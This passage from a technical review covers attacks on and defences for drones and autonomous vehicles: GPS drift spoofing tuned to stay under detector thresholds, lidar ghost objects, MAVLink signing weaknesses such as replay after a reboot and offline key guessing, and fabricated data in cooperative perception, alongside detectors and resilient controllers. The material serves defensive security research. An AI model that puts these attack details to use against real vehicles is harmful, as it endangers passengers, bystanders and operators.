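But a more elaborate estimator is not necessarily safer. Many also use the GPS residual to correct the drone's estimated speed. If each metre of residual adds 0.2 m/s to the estimated speed, an attacker who holds the residual at 0.5 m adds 0.1 m/s at every reading, or 1 m/s every second. After ten seconds the position estimate is about 60 m off, compared with 10 m for the simple estimator. The engineer therefore has to check the speed against something other than GPS.

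Keeping the sign of the residual also helps. Ordinary noise points in all directions and mostly cancels out, whereas a drift attack pushes the same way every time. A test that adds up signed residuals can therefore work with a much smaller allowance. However, it takes longer to reach a decision, and a steady wind that the motion model does not include can also trigger it.

These drift figures are upper limits, since ordinary noise uses up part of the allowance. An attacker would also find it hard to hold a false signal half a metre ahead of an estimate they cannot see. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, reports that GPS spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, because of noise and because attackers rarely know the exact equipment. Still, *Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) showed that attacks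 designed to stay under the threshold can get past detectors of this kind.

### Which sensor errors reach the motors

A false reading that no detector catches may still do no harm. Before it can affect the motors, it has to pass through modules that combine sensor readings, track objects and plan a path, and any of these can cancel its effect.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues map these routes in a System Error Propagation Graph, whose nodes are attacks, software errors and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes carries a condition that must hold for the error to spread. The nodes also have attributes. Precision describes how closely the attacker controls the error, and continuity describes whether it persists from frame to frame.

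The worked example is an attack on a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker sends false pulses to make the car detect a vehicle that is not there. Making this ghost vehicle appear very close would trigger an emergency stop directly, but faking an object within about 5 m of a modern lidar is difficult because a close object returns a dense pattern of points. It is more practical to place a moving ghost at medium range. The tracking module accepts it as a real vehicle, the prediction module calculates that it will soon cross the car's path, and the planner brakes hard. Each module processes its false input correctly, but their combined effect is that the car reacts to a ghost at medium range as it would to one close by.

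| Error | Where it can stop | When it can get through |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor misses an object | Another sensor still detects it | The attack affects both sensors, or the software trusts the affected one more |
| An object vanishes for one frame | The tracker bridges the gap | The object vanishes in nearly every frame |
| A ghost object appears at medium range | It is too far away to require braking | It moves, and the software predicts a collision |
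| A parked car seems to shift slightly | Apollo, Baidu's driving software, makes no prediction for objects that hardly move | The software predicts the paths of parked cars too |
| GPS reports a false position | Other position sensors outweigh it | The error grows slowly while the software relies mainly on GPS |
| Loud sound disturbs a gyroscope | A second unit with a different resonance is unaffected | The software relies mainly on the disturbed unit |

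Position errors spread particularly widely because the software uses the vehicle's own position to work out where everything else is. Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in recorded driving data. All other vehicles then appeared displaced, and in their example the prediction module wrongly predicted that another car would accelerate towards theirs. The GPS-only estimator described above could build up an error of that size within a second. In another test they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the combined camera and lidar detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. The lidar readings were accurate but old, so a check of their values alone could pass them, and the software must also check their timestamps.

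Both tests illustrate such failures but do not show how often they happen, and the graph gives no probabilities. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of attacks from papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty.

The review also shows how little researchers know about complete vehicles. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or position estimates, researchers had tested only four against software that combines several sensors. The other 55 may be harmless to a vehicle that runs such software, or they may work after some adaptation. The review leaves out machines in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a model has no separate tracker or planner that could stop an error, and no messages between components that an investigator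 could examine.

### Keeping the drone in the air

An alarm is of little use to a flying drone unless the drone can respond to it. The simplest response is to ignore the bad sensor, but the software must first identify it. When two sensors disagree, either could be wrong. With three, the software can use the two that agree, unless the attacker has corrupted both in the same way.

If the drone has no spare sensor, software can replace a missing one by predicting its readings, but the predictions get worse with time. Suppose the drone loses GPS and calculates its position from an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 m/s². The position error is half the acceleration error times the time squared, which is 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. Software can therefore replace the sensor during a short attack or an immediate landing, but not during a long flight home.

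PID-Piper changes the controller instead. An ordinary feedback controller compares the planned position with the measured one and commands the motors to close the gap, so a false measurement directly affects the commands. A feed-forward controller works mainly from the planned manoeuvre, so it responds less to false readings, but also less to genuine ones, such as those caused by a gust. Dash, Li and colleagues trained a neural network as the feed-forward controller and tested it on six vehicles, three of them real. About one in six missions under attack still failed.

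*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single flight controller instead of switching between controllers. It trains the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a score for each result. First, a "teacher" network takes sensor data and information about the simulated attack, and condenses them into a description of the drone's state. The controller learns to fly using this description. Then a "student" network learns to produce nearly the same description from recent sensor readings alone, because information about the attack isn't available in real flight.

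Dash, Chan and colleagues report that ARMOR kept drones safer than conventional methods and coped better with attacks that were not in its training data. The teacher still needs simulated attacks to learn from. If a slow drift produces the same recent readings as an ordinary flight, the student cannot tell them apart. ARMOR also gives an investigator little evidence, because it never flags a sensor as bad. The student's description of the state is a list of numbers without individual meanings, so nobody can tell from it when the network began to discount the GPS.

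*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, gives the example of Learn2Recover, in which drones learn corrective behaviour from earlier failures and disturbances. As with all learning during operation, an attacker who causes the disturbances also influences what the drones learn.

### Replacing a compromised part of the software

All of these methods assume that the autopilot program is intact. An attacker can also break into the program, for example by sending a message longer than the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can redirect the program. Existing defences detect such a break-in and stop the program, which is reasonable on an office computer but brings down a drone.

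*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) replaces the affected part of the program and lets the rest continue. Before the flight, it divides the autopilot code into compartments, each a group of closely related functions with their own data. It identifies each compartment's inputs and outputs, records them during normal operation and trains a small neural network to imitate the compartment. In flight, a separate monitor checks for forbidden jumps in the program. When it detects one, Chameleon replaces the compartment with its network. The network accepts only a fixed-length list of numbers, so the overlong message that broke the original code is unlikely to work on it.

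Salehi and Pattabiraman tested Chameleon on four simulated and three real vehicles running PX4 or ArduPilot. They counted a mission as failed if the vehicle ended more than 10 m from its destination. Vehicles using Chameleon completed all five missions that were attacked, with an average deviation of 7.8 m. The average was 48.2 m with Gecko, an earlier method that makes the disabled compartment return a default value. Chameleon slowed the software by 8.5% on average and made it about 9% larger.

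The average deviation was 5.4 m even without an attack, so much of the 7.8 m probably comes from imperfect imitation. Deviations this large are acceptable for a drone surveying a field, but they would make a delivery drone miss its landing pad.

The results also rest on the strong assumptions that the monitor detects the break-in and identifies the right compartment, and that the attacker has not tampered with the training data, the hardware or Chameleon itself. Chameleon needs the autopilot's source code or an intermediate form of it from the compiler, but Huang and colleagues expect the operators of a military drone to receive no source code from the manufacturer. Chameleon does not address sensor spoofing or attacks that change stored data without redirecting the program.

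PID-Piper, ARMOR and Chameleon share an author, Pattabiraman, so their results do not independently confirm each other. All three also use a learned model to help control the vehicle, and Chameleon can switch to one mid-flight. A drone that took off on conventional code may therefore crash while a neural network is controlling part of it. An investigator would need the time of the switch, the name of the compartment and the weights of the replacement network.

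### Reading an alarm after a crash

A useful alarm record contains the time, the sensor, the residual and the value of *S*. The alarm comes some time after the trouble starts; in the earlier example, with a steady residual of 0.7 m, the delay was 1.1 seconds. An investigator can estimate the start from the last time *S* was zero, but only if the drone recorded *S* continuously.

The sensor named in the record may not be the faulty one, because a residual only shows that a reading and a prediction disagree. If an attacker disturbs the gyroscope and the motion model relies on it, the prediction becomes wrong and the residual of a working GPS receiver rises. A broken propeller can raise the residuals of several sensors at once, since the drone no longer responds to its motors as the model predicts.

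Even when the record identifies the right sensor, it does not prove there was an attack. The real flights in *UAV-SEAD* include position errors that nobody injected. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat technical findings as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause. They say the main difficulty is telling apart causes that look alike from outside. The same difficulty arises in the propagation graph, where many different attacks end in hard braking, so the braking alone does not identify the attack.

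The record contains the least information about the learned controller. In a demonstration announced by UC Irvine (2026), researchers used an umbrella with a special printed pattern to lure target-tracking drones close enough to catch them in a net or make them crash. The camera recorded the umbrella correctly, and such an attack doesn't require false readings from any other sensor. The drone also moved as its motors drove it, so a physics-based check would not have raised an alarm. The same is true of the poisoned drone in Huang and colleagues' simulations, which learned to treat marked obstacles as clear air. A physics-based check tests whether the drone responds properly to its commands, not whether the commands make sense. The motion of a drone flying into a wall at full speed matches the motion model until the drone hits the wall, so the check may not raise an alarm before the impact.

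The lack of an alarm can still help an investigator if the drone recorded its residuals throughout the flight. If the residuals from independent sensors stayed small until the impact, a broken motor or a large GPS error is unlikely, and the decision to fly towards the wall is a more likely cause. The residuals do not show why the model made that decision. If the drone stored only its alarms, an empty record could just as well mean that the detector had stopped working or that the attacker had stayed below the threshold.

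## Securing the radio link between a drone and its operator

A physics-based check can show that a drone followed its commands, but not where they came from. Many commands arrive by radio from a ground station, and an attacker who can forge them does not need to feed false inputs to a sensor or a model.

*Machine Learning for Wireless Connectivity and Security of Cellular-Connected UAVs* (Challita, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2018) proposes neural networks for drones that connect through the mobile phone network. Huang and colleagues cite it as their example of a connectivity-based defence. Most of the paper covers ways to improve the connection, such as choosing base stations, planning routes with good reception and limiting interference. It also names a security threat for each of three uses of drones.

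| Use | Threat | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An attacker takes over the drone, or steals or delays its cargo | One network maps dangerous places from camera images; another predicts normal motion, so that the operator can notice departures from it |
| Live video | An attacker sends false data under another drone's identity | A network chooses which drones the base station should authenticate at each moment |
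| Road traffic | An attacker joins a swarm and alters the data its members share | Each drone learns from its own data and shares only the changes to its model |

Only the live-video remedy has been tested for security. A base station cannot authenticate a very large number of drones at once, so the network learns from the drones' past vulnerability which ones to check. In a simulation with 1,000 drones, this approach left fewer drones compromised than two other methods when many drones were vulnerable, but did no better when few were.

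None of these remedies checks whether a learned controller makes the right decision. The motion predictor could detect that a drone is flying away from its destination, but not whether a model, a forged command or the wind sent it off course. The road-traffic remedy, federated learning, comes closest to defending a model, because the drones no longer learn from each other's raw data. Challita and colleagues did not test it, and an attacker who has joined the swarm could still share a false model update. The remedies also add learned models that must themselves be defended. For example, an adversarial patch could mislead the network that maps dangerous places, because that network uses camera images.

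The protection available for ordinary drone links is a fairer test of connectivity-based defences than this example, which makes it easy to argue that such defences cannot explain a model's failure.

### How MAVLink 2 signs a message

Drones running PX4 or ArduPilot usually communicate with the ground in MAVLink, a compact message format. Operators use it to send commands, upload missions and set the boundaries the drone must stay within, as *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes. Each message has a checksum that reveals accidental errors, but an attacker who alters a message can compute a new checksum.

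MAVLink 2 therefore offers optional signatures. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains the procedure. The drone and the ground station hold the same 32-byte secret key. For each message, the sender computes

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

where + means joining the items end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into 256 bits that change unpredictably if any part of the input changes. The sender appends the link number, the timestamp and the signature to the message, 13 bytes in all. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the signatures differ.

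Cutting the hash from 256 bits to 48 saves 26 bytes per message, which matters on a slow radio. A random guess still has one chance in about 281 trillion of being right, so an attacker who sent 1,000 forgeries a second would need about 8,900 years on average. Guessing a weak key is easier. MAVLink allows operators to derive the key from typed text, and an attacker who has recorded a signed message can test likely passwords against it without contacting the drone.

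The timestamp protects against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. It counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and must rise with every message. The receiver discards a message if its timestamp is lower than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own time.

This protection can fail if the drone restarts with an outdated timestamp. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves its timestamp when the operator sets the key and after an orderly shutdown, but most operators turn the drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved timestamp therefore usually dates from when the key was set, and the drone may accept old recorded messages until it receives the current time.

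Signing messages stops outsiders from forging commands or altering them in transit. It doesn't hide the contents, prevent jamming, or protect against someone who has the key, which PX4 stores on the drone's memory card. PX4 also accepts three types of message without a signature, including collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing.

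Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested signing on a simulated 5G network. 5G radio encryption ends at the base station, which handles messages in readable form before passing them on. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a base station and rewrote navigation commands there. The ground station showed a normal session while the simulated drone followed the attacker's course. Encrypting the next stretch of the network did not help, because the attacker altered the commands before they reached it.

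In a test by Sonaglio and colleagues, MAVLink signing blocked altered commands, and delivery took about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without it. The test used short programs in place of a full autopilot, so it did not cover flight. When the researchers set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone also rejected the operator's genuine commands.

### Whether operators use signing

PX4 has signing switched off by default. To use it, the operator has to connect the drone by USB, set a key and change a setting. Without a key, PX4 accepts every message regardless of the setting.

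In March 2026, the US government added this default to its vulnerability database. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) warns that, without signing, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command shell on the drone. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and gives PX4's own signing feature as the remedy. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the matching advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists transport, emergency services and defence among the affected sectors.

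*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes MAVLink systems as typically running on implicit trust, and Sonaglio and colleagues note that some operators leave message signing disabled to make equipment easier to combine. Neither source gives a count, so the share of drones that use signing remains uncertain. An investigator should check whether signing was enabled on the crashed drone before assuming that its commands were authentic.

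### Encryption and separate networks

Encryption hides the contents of messages, whereas signing leaves them readable. Modern methods such as AES-GCM also detect alterations. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports that AES-GCM took 1.6 milliseconds to encrypt 256 bytes on a small 240 MHz microcontroller. At 50 such messages a second, encryption would take 8% of the processor's time.

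Video involves far more data but is usually processed on a faster computer. In *Securing the Sky* (2025), a Raspberry Pi 4B encrypted and decrypted 200 megabytes with AES in 9.29 seconds, or about 21 megabytes a second, which is well above the rate of ordinary compressed video. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) reviews an earlier test in which MAVLink's message rate stayed close to normal with another cipher, ChaCha20.

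Limited computing power is therefore only one obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns of extra delay on small drones and of the difficulty of adding encryption and key management to MAVLink equipment built for minimal overhead. Some telemetry radios have built-in AES encryption, but every radio in the network uses the same static key.

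An operator can reduce the risk of congestion, which encryption does not prevent, by separating the drone's traffic from that of other devices. Sonaglio and colleagues connected a drone, a ground station and an attacker's device to commercial Nokia 5G equipment. With the default settings, all three were on the same virtual network and could reach each other. When the attacker's device flooded the drone's connection with traffic, 12 of 210 commands failed to arrive. When it bounced traffic off another machine, 34 of 209 failed. Simple connection tests understated these failures, losing only 2 to 3% of their probes.

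On their simulated network, they moved the attacker's device to a separate virtual network to block the direct flood and used a filter to block the bounced traffic. Neither measure added measurable delay. They did not repeat these tests on the Nokia equipment, and separate virtual networks can still share hardware that gets congested.

The network operator's central systems need separation too. In another simulated attack, Sonaglio and colleagues crashed two of the programs that manage connections. The drone stayed connected until it moved to another base station. Its link then failed to recover, and the drone aborted the mission.

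### Intrusion detection inside the vehicle

An attacker who gets past the radio link may reach the network that connects the vehicle's computers. In many cars this network is a CAN bus, a shared cable on which every computer receives every message. A message's identifier shows its subject, such as speed or braking, but does not prove which computer sent it. A compromised entertainment system could therefore imitate the brake controller if both are on the same bus.

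Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication*, argue that encryption and authentication methods from other industries do not transfer easily to vehicles, and that traditional intrusion detectors can miss attacks that change form. Learned detectors are trained to recognise abnormal traffic. For example, if a speed reading normally arrives every 10 milliseconds, an extra one in between suggests an intruder. *Graph neural networks at war* (2026) describes a detector for UAVCAN, a CAN-based protocol for drones, that converts messages into a graph and analyses it with a neural network.

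False alarms are an even greater problem here than with camera filters, because a bus can carry 1,000 messages a second. At that rate, one false alarm per million messages would mean three or four an hour.

A bus detector would also have trouble detecting a misled model, because the model's commands come from the right unit at the right time. In PX4, many modules exchange messages within one computer, so those messages never reach the bus.

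### Genuine messages with false content

A valid signature proves that someone with the key sent a message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the content is true. Suppose a camera signs every frame it records, and one frame shows a road sign with an adversarial patch on it. The signature is valid because the camera did record that scene, but the model still misreads the sign. The same problem affects vehicles that share what they detect, because a car that has not been hacked can still sign a false report if its camera input is misleading.

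SMACCMPilot, an autopilot from a US military research project, accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format. However, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that a correctly formatted command can still harm the drone if the protocol allows it.

A drone can follow the wrong flight plan even without an attacker. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes a fault in which a drone running ArduPilot kept waypoints from a failed upload. At the next upload, it accepted fewer waypoints than the ground station had announced, and midway through the mission it began to follow the old flight plan. Signatures would not have prevented this, because the old waypoints could have been genuine too.

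*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) separates defences for the command link of electric passenger aircraft from defences for their cameras. For the command link, it lists encryption, authenticated messages and a second radio path. To protect cameras against adversarial patches, it lists defences such as PatchCleanser and comparison with lidar.

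### Moving perception to a server

A weak link does more damage when the vehicle's perception depends on it. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot car that runs nearly all its computing on a server. The car sends its camera frames to the server, where a YOLOv8 model detects signs, traffic lights and vehicles, and a second network finds the lane. A conventional controller on the server computes the speed and steering and sends them back to the car.

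For the image attack, they assumed the attacker had full access to the detector, and they altered each frame on the server just before detection. The strongest alterations changed each pixel by at most about 4% of the brightness range. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of objects the detector found.

| Frames | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
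| Unaltered | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Altered in one step | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Altered in ten steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A signed link would not have stopped this attack, because the frames changed after they arrived. It could stop an attacker from altering frames on the way, which is a realistic risk here because Al Islam and El-Wakeel's recording of the network traffic shows the images travelling unencrypted.

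They tested the network separately, by adding delay or packet loss while the car drove around a track with three stop signs.

| Network condition | Signs at which the car stopped |
|---|---|
| Normal | All three |
| 100 ms delay | All three |
| 150 ms delay | None |
| 250 ms delay | None |
| 0.5% packet loss | First and second |
| 2% packet loss | First only |
| 5% packet loss | First only |

With the worst delay and loss, the car also left its lane and failed to complete laps. The table gives only one outcome for each sign, so it doesn't show how often the car would miss a sign under the same conditions. The text also contradicts the table, since it reports that the car stopped at all three signs with 0.5% loss.

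Small packet loss rates can have large effects because each frame takes many packets. If a frame fills 20 packets, a 2% loss rate means a third of frames lose at least one. The car used TCP, a protocol that resends missing packets and holds back later data until they arrive, so packet loss also causes delay.

The limits for a slow robot do not apply to a full-size car, which at 50 mph travels 3.4 m in 150 milliseconds. Delays can also be much longer on a congested network. When Sonaglio and colleagues flooded the drone's connection on the Nokia equipment, the median round trip was 25 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took 600 milliseconds or more. A car at 50 mph would travel at least 13 m in that time.

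Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that image attacks and network faults make each other worse, but they don't measure the two together. The conclusion is plausible because a detector that misses a sign in one frame may find it in the next, and delay leaves less time to find it before the car reaches the junction.

Because a server receives the frames and runs the model, investigators can still recover both after a crash that destroys the car, if the operator stored the frames and the version of the model in use.

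### What a message log can establish

DFRWS's *Built To Fall* (2026), the announcement of a digital forensics workshop, reports that investigators of many recent drone incidents struggled to tell accidents from attacks because they lacked evidence. A log of signed messages can provide some of that evidence.

Suppose a drone turns sharply and hits a building. If its log contains every message it accepted, all with valid signatures, and none of them ordered the turn, an outsider probably did not order it over that link. The investigator can concentrate on the drone's sensors and software, including any learned model. The log should also include rejected messages, because a burst of them may indicate a failed attack or just a wrong clock.

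The ground station needs its own log. In Sonaglio and colleagues' experiment with altered commands, comparing that log with the drone's would show what the operator had sent and what the attacker had replaced it with. It would also reveal commands that never arrived.

Signed timestamps establish the order of messages from one sender on one link, but the exact time is less certain. A device without a clock can start from a saved value, and it moves its time forward whenever it receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp. An investigator should therefore compare the timestamps with the GPS time in the flight log.

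Ordinary logs may not contain the signatures, because MAVLink's documentation advises developers to remove them before storing messages so that attackers cannot collect them from published logs and use them against the system. The log still shows which messages the software recorded, but an investigator cannot use the signatures to check whether someone edited the file. A manufacturer could keep the signed originals in a restricted store or sign the whole log.

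The shared key creates another problem, because the operator could use it after the crash to create a correctly signed command that the drone never received. Anyone who found the memory card in the wreckage and read the key could do the same. Digital signatures avoid this by giving each sender a private key that nobody else holds. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists non-repudiation among their benefits, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. However, signatures use more data and processing time. In the microcontroller tests above, each signature was 64 bytes long and took 3.5 milliseconds to check.

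A log of the radio link also cannot record decisions that were never sent over it. If an onboard model turned the drone, the last command in the log may be a genuine instruction that the operator sent minutes earlier. Huang and colleagues' technique sends the model's updates to the ground as well, but it needs a secure link to deliver them.

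## Vehicles that check each other's perception over a network

A signature cannot show whether a message is true. This matters most in cooperative perception, where nearby vehicles exchange sensor data and each detects objects in the combined data. A car can then detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry if another car has a clear view. Vehicles can also use the shared data to check each other, because two cars that scan the same stretch of road should agree on whether something is there.

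### What the vehicles send

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three forms of shared data: raw lidar scans, feature maps and lists of detected objects. A feature map is a grid of numbers that a neural network computes from a scan partway through detection. Each cell corresponds to a small patch of road.

| Shared data | Bandwidth | What the receiver can check |
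|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | Highest | Whether the points obey the physics of a lidar and match its own scan |
| Feature maps | Medium | How far the numbers differ from those of other vehicles |
| Object lists | Lowest | Whether an object stands where its own lidar measured open road |

Sharing raw sensor data takes far more bandwidth than sharing a list of detected objects. A lidar that measures 600,000 points a second, at 16 bytes a point, produces about 77 megabits a second. A list of 50 objects, each described by eight four-byte numbers and sent ten times a second, needs 0.13 megabits a second. Most research systems compromise by sharing feature maps, but these are the hardest to check because a single number in the map has no fixed physical meaning.

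### Exposing a deceived lidar

False laser pulses can make a car's lidar miss a real obstacle or detect a vehicle that isn't there. The car can compare the lidar with its camera, but an attacker may deceive both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead compared it with a neighbouring car's lidar in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. They reasoned that existing spoofing equipment can target only one lidar at a time, so the false points will be missing from the neighbour's scan.

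Their method has four steps:

1. Each car's scan gives a set of occupied areas, which include the ground hidden behind each obstacle.
2. The car under attack requests its neighbour's scan and converts it to its own coordinates.
3. If an obstacle in its own scan extends outside the neighbour's occupied areas, the software classifies it as fake.
4. The software steers around only the places that are occupied in both scans.

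Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that these places contain every real obstacle in the area that both cars scan. In a simulation with two cars 20 m apart, the method removed a fake obstacle 8 m ahead of one car. When false points hid a pedestrian from that car's detector, the method still included the pedestrian in the area to avoid. The team simulated only three attacks and one scene without an attack, so there is no detection rate.

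The method protects a car from a spoofed sensor by relying on a neighbour's data, which the car cannot verify. The proof assumes at most one attack, so it does not cover a dishonest neighbour. If the neighbour reports open road where a pedestrian is standing, step 3 classifies the pedestrian as fake and step 4 lets the car drive through that spot.

### False data from a legitimate participant

Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one of the participating cars. The attacker changes the data before the car's software signs and sends it, so message authentication does not help.

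They tested the attack in simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, using 300 scenes for adding a vehicle and 300 for removing one. The table gives the success rates.

| Shared data | Fake vehicle added | Real vehicle removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The figures for added vehicles come from a lenient test, which counted any overlap between the detected object and the intended position as a success for the attacker. Removing a vehicle from an object list almost always failed, since the vehicle stays on the combined list as long as one honest car reports it. Attacks on feature maps required full access to the detection model, but every participating car carries a copy.

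For a more realistic test, Zhang, Jin and colleagues drove three lidar-equipped Lincoln cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests in Michigan. They recorded eight five-second scenarios and emulated the attacks on the recordings, so no car drove under attack. The attacks succeeded in 79 to 95% of frames, depending on the type. In one scenario, Baidu's Apollo software stopped a right-turning car to let a non-existent vehicle pass. In another, the attack hid an approaching car, and Apollo registered a collision as its car pulled out of a parking place.

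Raw scans allow a physical check, because a laser beam normally returns from the first solid surface it meets. CARLO, an earlier detector, looks for objects that too many beams seem to pass through. It detected 78% of the raw-scan attacks, with false alarms in 4% of cases. When the attacker limited the number of such beams, detection fell to 64% and false alarms rose to 15%. When the attacker avoided such beams altogether, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

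### Comparing maps of the road

Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore proposed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which vehicles check each other's perception. Each car broadcasts a map of about 10 kilobytes that marks the areas around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car shifts the moving objects in each map to allow for differences in timing. It then looks for places that are free in one map and occupied in another, merges the maps and compares the result with the objects it has detected. A vehicle detected on free road suggests that an attacker has added a false one, and an occupied area with no detected vehicle suggests that an attacker has removed a real one.

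According to the paper's abstract, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with under 3% false alarms. The detection rates in the detailed results for the simulated attacks are lower, at 81 to 84%. On the Mcity recordings, CAD detected 85.3% of anomalies with 2.6% false alarms, and its warnings came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. It was less reliable with small objects, because a minor error in a map can be as large as a person, and false alarms rose to about 14% in the pedestrian tests.

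An adaptive attacker can send a false map that agrees with the false data, but the honest maps will still conflict with the detected objects. The attacker can also contradict the honest maps on purpose, because CAD treats disputed areas as unknown. A car always keeps its own map, however. With that map alone, it detected 70 to 78% of wrongly added objects, compared with 80 to 85% when it used all the maps. For missing objects, the rate fell from about 40% to between 24 and 29%. (These rates are lower than the attack detection rates partly because they include ordinary detection errors.)

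CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the attacked spot. In the simulated scenes, maps from honest vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. Coverage would be lower on a road with fewer connected cars.

### Three cars at a junction

Suppose cars A, B and C can all see the middle of a junction. C sends false data showing a van there, while A and B detect open road. If A takes a majority vote, it rejects C's report by two to one and can continue.

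Suppose a lorry blocks A's and B's view of a side street, and C reports a cyclist coming out of it. A and B have no evidence about the cyclist, so the cars cannot settle the matter by voting. If A ignores the report and the cyclist is real, A may hit the cyclist. If A acts on every such report, an attacker who controls C can stop traffic at any time. A reasonable compromise is for A to slow down when a single car reports an obstacle, but never to speed up because a single car reports a clear road. This limits an attacker to causing delays and unnecessary braking, but it also gives up part of the benefit of sharing.

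In general, let *n* be the number of vehicles that can see a spot and *f* the number of them that send false data. If all honest vehicles report correctly, they win the vote when

*n* − *f* > *f*, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1

Outvoting one attacker therefore takes three vehicles in total, including the attacker, and outvoting two takes five. Only vehicles that can see that spot count towards these totals, so ten connected cars at a junction do not help if nine of them are behind the lorry.

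Honest vehicles also make mistakes. The table gives the probability that the majority is right, assuming honest vehicles are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently.

| Cars that see the spot | All honest | One always reports the opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – |
| 3 | 97% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 98% |

With three cars, one of them an attacker, a majority vote is correct only if both honest cars are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Car A would do better to rely on its own sensors, which are right 90% of the time. Voting improves on that only once five cars can see the spot.

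The errors may not be independent either. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that a specially shaped object can deceive more than one lidar, and cars with the same detection model are likely to make the same mistake. An attacker with several sets of credentials could also pose as several cars.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also send the false data only to the victim. The other cars would then see nothing suspicious and vote that C is honest. Computer scientists study this as the Byzantine generals problem. If participants can receive conflicting messages and cannot prove to each other what they received, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee that the honest ones reach the same verdict when *f* members are dishonest. Digital signatures ease this requirement, because two cars that compare contradictory signed messages can prove that the sender contradicted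 itself.

### Attacks where nobody else can see

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the side-street problem "verification asymmetry". Shared data is most useful where the receiver has no view of its own, which is also where it is hardest to check. The paper's attack keeps the shared data accurate where the victim can check it and falsifies it elsewhere. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a network learns to avoid places where the vehicles' views would conflict.

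Many defences look for agreement within a single frame. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes one of them, ROBOSAC, which combines data from random subsets of neighbours and compares the results with what the car perceives alone. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) criticises ROBOSAC for needing an advance estimate of the share of attackers, which is usually unknown, and offers a defence that doesn't need one. Lin and colleagues evaded ROBOSAC and another consensus defence nearly every time, without access to the victim's model.

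Their own defence, STTrust, compares several frames and keeps a trust score for each sender. It looks for objects that suddenly appear, jump or vanish, and rejected more than 90% of these attacks. A false vehicle that moved smoothly into view would be harder to detect this way. Trust scores also take time to build up, and cars that meet at a junction may be in contact for only a few seconds.

The harm that blind-spot attacks can do is disputed. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that the false objects are usually too far away to matter, and give an example in which the nearest was more than 20 m from the victim. But in the right-turn scenario at Mcity, the ghost vehicle in the victim's blind spot made the victim stop because their paths crossed.

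### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao instead falsified the position of a real vehicle close to the victim, by at most 0.5 m per frame. CAD does not treat such a small shift as a conflict, but over several frames the tracking software interprets the shifts as the start of a lane change. In a driving simulator, the attack caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs. When they falsified a stopped vehicle's position to place it outside the victim's lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs.

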